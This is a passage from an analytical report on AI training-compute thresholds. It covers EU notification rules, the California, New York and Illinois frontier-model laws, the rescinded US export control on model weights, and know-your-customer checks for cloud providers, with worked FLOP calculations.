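Providers can estimate the total from the hardware or from the model's architecture, choosing whichever method suits each part of the work. In its hardware example for the H100, the Commission uses the dense 16-bit rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s and assumes 50% utilisation.

The architecture method's basic calculation multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. The guidelines offer 6 × parameters × tokens as a shortcut for some dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token. For Reflection's Beam, a mixture-of-experts model, the shortcut puts pre-training at seven times the threshold if all parameters are counted, but at a third of the threshold if only the active ones are.

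A footnote adds that the number of parameters should be much larger than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the model's input. Every current language model easily meets that condition. However, Kaplan and colleagues, whose 2020 paper the guidelines cite, apply the condition to the width of the model's layers instead of the number of parameters, and a model trained on very long texts may not meet it. Such a model performs many extra operations to relate distant tokens to each other, and the shortcut leaves them out.

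The estimate must be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. This margin is fairly generous for a company that can measure its own utilisation, but the shortcut alone can cause a larger error. The correct factor can be as high as 8 for some models, rather than 6. If a provider used 6 for a model that needed 8, the true total would be 33% above its estimate.

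The provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts, because they allocate computing capacity well in advance. The notice can therefore be due before training begins. It must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring the total for as long as it develops the model, including after release, because the guidelines treat all its later work as part of the same model.

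### A borderline model

Suppose a company plans to pre-train a dense model with 120 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. Some of those tokens are synthetic. An older model with 200 billion parameters generates 2 trillion tokens, and the company keeps a quarter of them for its private use. After pre-training, the company fine-tunes the new model on 100 billion tokens and runs reinforcement learning in which the model generates another 1 trillion tokens. The amounts in the last two rows of the table are assumed.

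| Activity | Calculation | FLOP | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 120 billion × 12 trillion | 8.6 × 10^24 | yes |
| Generating synthetic data | 2 × 200 billion × 2 trillion | 8.0 × 10^23 | yes, all of it |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × 120 billion × 100 billion | 7.2 × 10^22 | yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 × 120 billion × 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | yes |
| Recalculating results in pre-training | 2 × 120 billion × 12 trillion | 2.9 × 10^24 | no |
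| Failed experiments | | 5.0 × 10^23 | no |
| Testing, and training a reward model | | 3.0 × 10^23 | no |

The chips perform about 1.4 × 10^25 operations in all, of which 1.07 × 10^25 count. The company has to notify the Commission of a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, although pre-training alone would have stayed below the threshold. It is debatable whether 2 of the 10 operations per parameter in reinforcement learning should count, because they go into comparing the text with a reference copy of the model, a step the guidelines do not mention. Without them, the total is still 1.05 × 10^25.

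The synthetic data makes more difference. If the 2 trillion tokens came from a public dataset, the company could leave out the 8.0 × 10^23 FLOP used to generate them. The total would fall to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the company would not have to give notice for an otherwise identical model. The Commission excludes this computation because public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. The wording of the exclusion would also cover a company that published its own synthetic data shortly before training to stay below the threshold, even though the Commission's reason would not apply.

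With a 30% margin, a reported total of 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP is compatible with a true total anywhere from 7.5 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25. The same margin means that a company that estimates 8 × 10^24 in good faith may have crossed the threshold, but it has no duty to notify until it learns that it has.

The deadline for the notice depends on the company's plans. If it plans all four counted stages from the start, it knows before pre-training that the model will cross the threshold, and the two weeks start then. If it plans every stage except the reinforcement learning, its estimate is 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and it can release the model without a notice. If it decides six months later to add the reinforcement learning, the model will move into the upper tier while already on the market, and the company will have two weeks from when it knows this to give notice.

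### When another company modifies the model

If someone other than the original provider continues training a model, the guidelines treat them as the provider of the modified model when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model is in the upper tier and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is not. If the original is in the upper tier, the modified model is presumed to be there too, and the new provider must notify the Commission. The new provider's documentation only needs to cover the modification.

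For the borderline model at 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is about 3.6 × 10^24. A second company that trained it on 3 trillion more tokens would use 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP and have no provider duties. It would reach the limit at slightly under 5 trillion tokens. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission describes such cases as exceptional and expects most fine-tuning to remain outside the rule. According to the guidelines, the threshold is relative because the same additional data takes more computation on a larger model, so a fixed figure would treat modifiers of large and small models unequally.

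The rule leaves a gap just below the threshold. The version of the borderline model with public synthetic data took 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If a second company trains it on 4 trillion more tokens, using another 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the total rises to 1.3 × 10^25. The second company does not become a provider, because it used less than a third of the original computation, and the original provider doesn't have to count another company's training. If the original provider had done the same training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission. The Commission could respond that the one-third criterion is only indicative, since the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

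### California, New York and Illinois

The state laws use the executive order's threshold, ten times the European one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

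The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, adopted the same definition almost word for word. Under all three laws a foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. None of the three definitions includes the order's lower limit for biological models.

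The clause on later training closes the gap that the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal left by setting its limit per training run. The developer in that example used 7 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, a total of 1.1 × 10^26, so its model is a frontier model under all three states' laws.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute figure | more than 10^26 | more than 10^26 | more than 10^26 |
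| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | added | added | added |
| Revenue test for a "large" developer | over $500 million | over $500 million | over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| In force | since 1 January 2026 | from 1 January 2027 | from 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

The dates come from three law-firm summaries: Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) and *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In Illinois, large developers must file a disclosure statement from the start of 2027. From the start of 2028, they must also publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year.

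None of the three definitions mentions synthetic data, failed experiments, recalculated results or a margin of error. If every row of the borderline model is multiplied by ten, pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together come to 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the state limit, and generating the synthetic data brings the total to 1.07 × 10^26, just over it. The statutes say that the quantity "shall include" the listed stages, so other stages may count too. The EU guidelines settle whether synthetic data counts, but under the state laws a regulator could argue that the developer used that computation to train the model, and the developer could answer that generating data comes before the training run and is not part of it.

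The state laws are also unclear about models trained by more than one company. Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights, and company B adds 2 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the result a frontier model if A's work counts as "the original training run". In California and New York, however, a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the specification. On the most natural reading, neither company fits that definition. A regulator could argue that the specification includes the original run, so B's total should include A's computation. The statutes have no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule to settle the question.

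The words "intends to use" also affect when a developer is covered. In California and New York, a developer partway through training a model already counts as a frontier developer before reaching 10^26 operations if it plans to use that many. Illinois's definition omits these words and covers a person who "initiates the training of" a frontier model using the required computing power, which probably has the same effect but is less explicit.

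### Cost, distillation and company size

Earlier bills combined a compute threshold with a cost threshold. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, based on average market prices for cloud computing when training began. According to the summary in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model. That is 30% of the original training compute for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, close to the EU's one third. It is only 3% for a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, for which the EU threshold would be about 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

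The first version of New York's RAISE Act included the same $100 million condition. As the National Law Review describes it, that version also covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own computation cost more than $5 million. The 2026 amendment removed both the cost condition and the distillation clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A distilled model is now covered only if it reaches 10^26 FLOP in its own right.

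A cost condition raises the effective compute limit whenever computing gets cheaper. On Clark's assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $119 million, so the two conditions roughly coincided in 2024. If the price per chip-hour halved, a developer could use about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP before spending $100 million. On Clark's lower estimate of $69 million, the effective limit would have been over 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP from the start. A regulator would also have had to check the developer's assessment of market prices, not just its count of operations.

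The three enacted laws use the company's revenue instead. A 2025 draft of SB 53 defined a "large developer" by computation alone, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The final text defines a large frontier developer as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

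A smaller company that crosses 10^26 FLOP is still covered, but the revenue test determines which duties apply. In California, it must publish a short report when it releases a model, with details such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers have to publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, and to report regularly on the risks of using their models internally. New York's clause on civil penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations, names only large frontier developers, which widens the difference between them and smaller companies.

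The California legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford a compliance department, but a poor guide to what its model can do, and a revenue threshold misses well-funded developers with little revenue. A start-up that has raised $2 billion from investors and earned $50 million last year could pay for a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP several times over on Clark's figures, yet it would face only the lighter duties. A new laboratory inside a large technology company would face the full set from its first frontier model, because the revenue of affiliates counts. The legislature acknowledged part of this problem in SB 53's findings, which state that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be needed.

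EU law makes no such distinction for models in the upper tier, so the start-up and the technology company would have the same duties at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

### A presumption compared with a fixed definition

Under the state laws, a general-purpose model with a total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP is a frontier model even if it performs badly, and one with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP is not, even if it outperforms every model above the limit. The definitions include no procedure for developers to contest this and no power for regulators to add a model. A developer that knows its model's total can tell whether the model is a frontier model, and no official has to judge how capable it is.

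Under the EU's presumption, a provider can try to show that a model above 10^25 FLOP is unremarkable, and the Commission can designate a capable model below that figure. This flexibility fits the evidence that computation is a crude proxy for capability. It also makes the EU's lower threshold easier to defend, because a provider whose model is covered needlessly can contest the presumption. But the provider can't be sure that its arguments will succeed, and it has to comply while it waits for a decision. Providers of models below the threshold also face uncertainty, since the Commission could still designate them. To make these decisions, the Commission needs staff who can assess benchmark results and forecasts of a model's abilities.

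A fixed definition also depends more on someone updating the number. The Commission can amend the EU threshold itself, but in California any new figure would have to pass the legislature. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training if the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

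## The 2025 US export control on model weights

The EU and state laws impose duties on the developer of a large model but do not restrict where the developer sends it. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department used the 10^26 figure to restrict exports of model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added entry 4E091 to the export-control list. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least that many operations, and the rule required a licence to send them abroad. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*, these would have been the first export controls on model weights.

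The rule also limited how many advanced chips countries and individual buyers could receive. The department never enforced any of the rule and formally removed most of it in November 2026.

### Parameters and operations

The control applied to a model's "parameters", which the rule defined as any value learned during training, such as weights and biases. It did not apply to the model's architecture or the code that runs it. Developers often publish their architecture and code, and competitors can reverse-engineer them, but a model without trained weights produces meaningless output. The bureau also noted that anyone who holds the weights can more easily remove safeguards, such as a chatbot's refusal to help with weapons.

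"Operations" include pre-training and any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not the collection and curation of the training data. Operations from all training stages are therefore added together, as they are under the state laws. The same bureau's reporting proposal of September 2024 had instead set its limit per training run.

Leaving out data curation makes little difference to the total. Using a 10-billion-parameter model to filter 15 trillion tokens for quality takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP, at 2 operations per parameter per token. This is 0.3% of the limit.

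Synthetic data is harder to classify because the definition in the rule's preamble does not mention it. An exporter could argue that having an older model write training text counts as collecting data. The bureau could answer that computing text that did not exist before is more than collection. The state laws leave the same question open. Under the rule, as under those laws, the answer could decide whether a model close to 10^26 operations was covered.

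### Who needed a licence

The licence requirement applied to every destination, but the bureau's policy depended on where the recipient had its headquarters. Companies based in the United States or in one of 18 listed allies and partners, including Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, could receive controlled weights without an individual licence. They could also store the weights in most other countries if the facility met the rule's security standards, but not in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. For recipients based anywhere else, the bureau would have applied a presumption of denial.

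A British company could therefore have kept a controlled model in a secure data centre in Brazil, while a Brazilian company would probably not have got a licence to keep the same model there. The Brazilian company could still have used the model over the internet, because the rule added no restrictions on access through applications or APIs.

4E091 also covered models trained outside the United States. US export law can apply to a foreign product if the equipment that made it is subject to US controls, and the rule extended this principle to weights trained on controlled chips. If the Brazilian company had trained its own closed model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations on H100s in São Paulo, it would have needed a US licence to send the weights to Mexico. Fine-tuning the model on uncontrolled chips or quantizing it (storing the weights with fewer bits) would not have removed the requirement. The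 bureau justified this by saying that nobody could train a model of that size without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with US technology.

### Open models and the moving line

4E091 did not cover published weights, however much computation their training used. Two notes to the entry extended this exemption to some closed models. Both notes depended on N, the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one, judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks.

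A closed model was exempt if its training took fewer than N operations, where N was the most used to train any open model. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download. The exemption made the effective limit for a model trained from scratch the higher of 10^26 and N. In January 2025 the bureau knew of no open model above 10^26 operations, so the limit was 10^26. If a developer in any country had released an open model above that figure, the limit would have risen without an amendment to the rule.

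The other note exempted closed models built on open ones if the additional training took no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of N, whichever was higher. The 25% figure is higher when N exceeds 8 × 10^25, so above that point the allowance grew with the capability of open models.

An exporter could judge for itself whether its model was exempt, using guidance from the bureau or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. It could also ask the bureau to classify the model. Either way, someone had to estimate N, which is much harder than counting the operations in a known training run. The number of operations used to train the best open model is only a starting point, because a more efficient developer might reach the same benchmark scores with half as many. A different choice of benchmarks could also change which open model counts as the most advanced.

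The note's wording also does not quite match the bureau's explanation. The bureau says in the preamble that closed models "less powerful" than the best open model need no licence, but the note compares training operations rather than capability. Suppose N is 2 × 10^26. An inefficient developer that used 3 × 10^26 operations on a mediocre closed model would need a licence even though a better model was available to everyone, while a very efficient developer that surpassed the best open model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would not need one.

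### When a fine-tuned open model becomes controlled

Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a second company continues training it and keeps the new weights to itself. In the simplest case, the published model is the most advanced one available and N equals its actual training compute. The allowance is then:

25% × 2 × 10^26 = 5 × 10^25 operations

The threshold for additional training is 5 × 10^25 operations, because this is higher than the fixed figure of 2 × 10^25. The company's closed version becomes controlled when additional training exceeds this threshold, which brings the model's total above 2.5 × 10^26 operations.

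For a dense model with 1 trillion parameters, the allowance covers about 8.3 trillion more training tokens at 6 operations per parameter and token. In reinforcement learning, at about 10 operations per parameter and token, it covers 5 trillion generated tokens. The cluster of 10,000 H100s from the earlier examples would need 146 days at 40% utilisation to use it up. A company that adapts an open model to legal work or customer service would stay far below the allowance, as the bureau intended.

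The result changes with N, even though the model the company starts from is the same:

| N | Allowance for additional training | Additional training at which the closed version is controlled | Total at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | above 2 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | above 3 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | above 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
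| 6 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | from 4 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 |

In the first two rows, the open model was trained inefficiently, so matching it would take fewer operations than its developer used. In the last row, another developer has since published a much stronger model. The company exceeds its allowance at 1.5 × 10^26 additional operations, but its model stays exempt because the total is still below N. Both exemptions fail only when the total reaches 6 × 10^26.

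The EU's rule for modified models sets its threshold at a third of the original model's training compute, or about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP here. A company can calculate this from one number, which the original developer may have published, and other developers' later releases do not change it. The US test is harder to apply, but it avoids restricting models that have fallen behind the models anyone can download.

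The definition of operations also settles whether the original developer's computation counts toward a derived model's total, which the state laws leave open. The derived-model allowance makes sense only if it does, because otherwise a company that added 5 × 10^25 operations would be well below 10^26 and would need no allowance. However, a company could apparently restart the count of additional training by publishing an intermediate version. If it added 4 × 10^25 operations, published the result and then added another 4 × 10^25 in private, only the second round would be additional training on published weights.

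### Chip quantities by country and by buyer

Alongside 4E091, the rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any destination, with exceptions. It covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, and some smaller chips with high performance for their size. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

Buyers based and located in the 19 listed places could generally obtain chips without a licence, while the bureau kept its strict rules for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. The quantity limits applied mainly to the large group in between, which included India, Brazil, Poland and Switzerland. The rule stated these limits in aggregate TPP:

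| Who the limit applied to | Aggregate TPP | Equivalent in H100s | Time for that many H100s to reach 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per calendar year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 in total, under ordinary licences | 790 million | 50,000 | 59 days |
| One approved company in one country, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 73 days |
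| The same company, last quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 | 29 days |
| The same company, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 9 days |

The TPP figures convert to round numbers of H100s, which suggests that the drafters started from chip counts. Except for the annual allowance for small buyers, the limits in the table apply to the installed stock, so chips that fail or are resold no longer count.

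A country's allocation could double if its government gave the United States security assurances. Once licensed exports had used up the allocation, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have refused further applications. But approved companies, which the rule calls national validated end users, had separate allocations. The bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gives the example of a company whose chips count against the host country's allocation until it wins approval, and against its own from then on. Several approved companies could operate in one country, so the figure of 790 million did not cap the country's total capacity.

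A third arrangement let companies from the 19 listed places build data centres in most of the world under a single approval. Each company could place at most 25% of the total computing capacity it owned outside the 19 places, and at most 7% in any one country outside them. US companies also had to keep at least half of their capacity in the United States. For example, a US cloud provider with the equivalent of a million H100s could have placed up to 70,000 in India.

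Except for the small-buyer allowance, these limits were high enough for an owner to train a model above 10^26 FLOP within a few months, which the bureau did not intend to prevent. It set the allocations for approved companies at about the cluster size that the most advanced models would have needed 12 months earlier, so that buyers in these countries would stay roughly one generation behind. The allocations therefore had to rise every few months, while the 10^26 FLOP threshold stayed fixed unless open models exceeded it.

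The rule also tied some chip exports to the training-compute limit. Before receiving chips under the exception for the 19 places, a buyer had to certify that it would get authorisation before renting them to companies from other countries to train a model covered by 4E091. A data centre in Norway with any number of chips could serve an Indian customer, but it needed authorisation if the customer wanted to train a closed-weight model using 10^26 operations.

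### The warning sign for cloud providers

The American subsidiary of a foreign company could rent a cluster in Texas, train a controlled model there and receive the weights without anything crossing a border. The export would happen later, when the subsidiary sent the weights to its parent, and the cloud provider might not know about it.

The bureau addressed this through its "Know Your Customer" guidance, which lists "red flags" that exporters are supposed to investigate. Red flag 28 applied when a provider was about to help train a 4E091 model for a customer that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, outside the 19 listed places. The provider should ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one before exporting. According to the guidance, a provider that ignored the risk could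 be aiding and abetting an export violation.

The red flag did not forbid the training, but the provider had to work out whether a model would be covered. Suppose the subsidiary rents 20,000 H100s for 150 days. At 40% utilisation, the run takes 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP and the red flag applies. At 30%, it takes 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP and the red flag does not apply, unless the customer has already trained the model elsewhere. The provider's invoice shows the number of chips and the dates, but the provider would have to ask about any earlier training.

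### Why the bureau wanted both controls

Without export controls, a foreign buyer could import enough chips to train a model similar to an advanced US one, or obtain the US model's weights and run it on far fewer chips than its training required. Restricting only chips or only weights would have left the other option open. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected that an adversary without the weights would have to train its own model, and that it would need thousands of advanced chips to do so.

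Weights also leak more easily than chips. A thief can copy weights and send them anywhere in seconds, after which no regulator can recall them, whereas a shipment of 50,000 chips is bulky and each chip can be in only one place. The bureau gave this as its reason for the presumption of denial and the security standards for storage. It made the chip licence worldwide because it knew of Chinese companies that had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without restrictions.

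The bureau chose 10^26 because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so a lower limit would have achieved little. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make weapons development and other dangerous activities significantly easier.

### Objections to the rule

Most of the public opposition concerned cost and trade. The chip designers Nvidia and AMD argued that the restrictions could push countries to buy Chinese technology instead, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule signalled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily rely on the United States for AI. The European Commission objected that the rule favoured some EU members over others, and said that every member state should be able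 to buy chips without limits. However, other AI companies supported the rule, according to Mondaq.

The bureau had anticipated the argument about cost. It said that approved buyers could still get large quantities of chips, that small orders would require little more than a notification, and that the three-year schedule of allocations would let companies plan. This reply doesn't address the point about China, which depends on whether Chinese suppliers could have met the demand. The complaints, as reported by ABC News, were about chips and the ranking of countries, so they have little bearing on 4E091, which would have affected very few models in early 2025.

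The objection that compute is a poor proxy for danger applies to 4E091, and matters more there than for a reporting rule, because a developer that crossed the threshold could lose a sale or a data-centre location rather than just having to file a report. The bureau called compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance, citing general agreement that more compute improves a model "given a fixed model architecture", and promised to consider better measures as they became available. The qualification about architecture is important because rival developers use different architectures, and training methods also improve. The exemptions could raise the limit as open models advanced, but they did not lower it when developers learned to build a dangerous model with less than 10^26 operations.

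The exemption for open models is harder to reconcile with the bureau's account of the danger. The bureau warns in the preamble that a terrorist group with an advanced model's weights could use its full capabilities permanently, yet a developer could avoid the licence requirement by publishing those weights. The bureau defended the exemption for the time being on the grounds that the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones, and that open models benefited independent safety researchers and small firms, including developers of translation software. It promised to keep monitoring the risks. The exemption was reasonable while no open model was known to exceed 10^26 operations, but the case for it would have been much weaker if a developer had published the weights of a frontier model.

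### Non-enforcement and removal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. The department said the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule.

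The announcement did not repeal the rule. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed the announcement after Senator Elizabeth Warren requested it in November 2025. GAO explained that the rule had taken effect on 13 January 2025 and that the May date was only the deadline for compliance. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make risk-based decisions about whether to comply with a rule that the government had said it would not enforce.

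The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule 18 months after the announcement, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026 and confirms that the department never enforced the earlier rule. The repeal removed 4E091, the extension to weights trained abroad, the exceptions for the 19 places and for small orders, and the approvals for data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the repeal left in place an exception for chip manufacturers and the worldwide reach of US controls over foreign-made advanced chips. The new rule also sets a TPP threshold for data centres that give Chinese companies remote access to such chips.

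## Customer checks by cloud providers: measuring what one customer uses

In 2023, Chinese companies that could not buy export-controlled chips could still rent them through US cloud providers, which had no legal duty to verify who their customers were. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed to close this gap with know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which banks use to establish who holds an account and who owns the company behind it. Cloud providers would check only customers whose compute use passed a threshold.

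### How the checks would work

Under the proposal, a provider would keep a running total of each customer's use and issue warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. To pass, a company would have to supply its registration documents, the names of its directors and the identity of its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controls it or owns at least 25% of it. It would also have to describe in general terms how it planned to use the computing power. The provider would compare the answers with government registers and keep records.

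The provider would report to the government only the minority of customers above the threshold that matched a "high-risk" profile, such as companies on a US sanctions list, companies with strong ties to a country of concern, and customers asking for far more computing power than the most advanced models currently need. The government could then order the provider to pause or end a reported customer's access. Egan and Heim also wanted to require a licence for selling above-threshold computing power to companies on the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations under special export restrictions.

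The authors supported chip export controls but considered them blunt. Once a chip is abroad, the exporting country cannot take it back or see how the owner uses it, and a buyer can combine many small, harmless-looking purchases into a large cluster. A cloud customer has computing power only while the provider supplies it. The provider knows how much each customer uses and can cut off one company without affecting others in the same country. Because providers can be this selective, the authors opposed a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers. They expected a ban to reduce US providers' market share and push China to build its own capacity.

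Suspending a customer's access stops only future computation. A customer that has already finished training and downloaded the weights can run the model elsewhere, so providers have to make their checks before or during the training run.

The threshold was to be a total number of operations, which the government would review regularly with industry. Egan and Heim argued that it should fall as better training methods achieve the same ability with less computation, but could rise if society learns to manage the risks of a given model. They suggested starting at about the compute used to train GPT-4. By December, in a comment to the Commerce Department, they supported starting at the executive order's figure of 10^26 operations because it left out existing models and would cover the next generation. In that comment, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim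 and Egan, 2023), they also recommended collecting totals for each region every six months, so that officials would notice a sudden rise in smaller rentals. Infrastructure as a service means renting out processors, storage and networks on which customers run their own software.

### From a bill to a number of operations

A provider can learn a good deal without reading a customer's data or code:

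| What the provider knows | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips | Peak rate available to the customer | Whether the chips are busy |
| Hours billed | Largest possible number of operations | Utilisation, number format, how many jobs shared the hours |
| Network layout | Whether the chips could train one large model together | Whether they do |
| Power draw | When the chips are busy, and whether they work in step | What they are calculating |

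Suppose a customer rents 2,000 H100s for 60 days. At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assume, the bill comes to $14.4 million. The provider can convert it into operations:

- 2,000 chips × 60 days × 24 hours = 2.88 million chip-hours
- 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 3,600 seconds = about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour at peak
- 2.88 million × 3.56 × 10^18 = about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP at peak
- 40% of that = about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP

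The third line is an upper bound only if the customer computes with 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers the upper bound doubles to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fifth of 10^26. The provider can therefore rule out a run above 10^26 FLOP on this rental from the bill alone. It cannot tell from the bill whether a run exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because that depends on the number format and the utilisation.

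A bill can also overstate the compute behind any one model. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer's total use may be two to four times that of the training run, because developers repeat and refine their work. On that estimate, the customer's 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP might produce a model trained with 1.0 to 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. But the bill leaves out any earlier training done elsewhere, by the customer or by the developer of the weights the customer started from.

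The assumed utilisation also affects when the checks begin. 10^26 FLOP takes 28 million H100-hours at peak rate and 70 million at 40% utilisation. A customer with 50,000 H100s uses 1.2 million chip-hours a day. If its provider counts at peak rate, the 50% warning comes on day 12, the 80% warning on day 19 and the count reaches the threshold on day 24. At 40% utilisation, the customer doesn't reach 10^26 FLOP until day 59. Counting at peak rate therefore leaves time for the checks, but it also means checking some customers that never reach the threshold. If the provider assumes 40% and the customer achieves 56%, the real total passes 10^26 on day 42, more than two weeks before the provider's count does.

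### Chips held, use accumulated or a run declared

A rule for cloud providers could apply when a customer holds a certain number of chips at once, uses a certain amount of compute over a period, or declares a training run of a certain size. The first limit is measured in FLOP/s and the other two in FLOP. The table compares them for five imaginary customers. The assumed limits are 20,000 H100s at once (about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s at 16 bits), 10^26 FLOP in any 12 months (counted at the chips' peak rate), and a declared run above 10^26 FLOP. The assumed utilisation during training is 40%.

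| Customer | Chips held | Accumulated use | Declared run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains one model on 50,000 H100s for 60 days | caught | caught | caught |
| Trains one model on 10,000 H100s for 300 days | missed | caught | caught |
| Trains one model on 50,000 H100s for 60 days but says it is running a chatbot | caught | caught | missed |
| Runs a chatbot on 30,000 H100s for a year | caught needlessly | caught needlessly | left alone |
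| Forecasts the weather on 30,000 H100s for a week | caught needlessly | left alone | left alone |

Each of the training runs in the first three rows takes just over 10^26 FLOP. A limit on chips held is the easiest to apply, because the provider knows the number when it signs the contract, but it misses a customer that trains slowly on fewer chips. A limit on accumulated use catches that customer, though perhaps only after months of training. Declarations identify the activity the regulator cares about, but they depend on the customer telling the truth.

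An accumulated total also needs a time period. If the count restarts every quarter, the customer with 10,000 H100s reaches at most 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP, even at peak rate, and stays below the 10^26 threshold. If it never restarts, a company that keeps 1,000 H100s running at that rate passes 10^26 after a little over three years, even if it has never trained a large model. Whatever the period, a provider that sees only its own bills will miss a customer that divides its work among several providers.

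Egan and Heim chose accumulated use but expected providers to know about most large cases in advance. Customers that need thousands of chips have to ask for them early and negotiate with sales staff. According to the December comment, negotiation usually begins at about 512 chips. Egan and Heim also expected few borderline cases, since most customers would stay far below the threshold and the rest would plan to exceed it from the start.

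### Telling training from running a finished model

A customer that runs a finished model for users (inference) can rent as many chips as one that trains a model. An appendix to the December comment lists signs that could help a provider distinguish the two.

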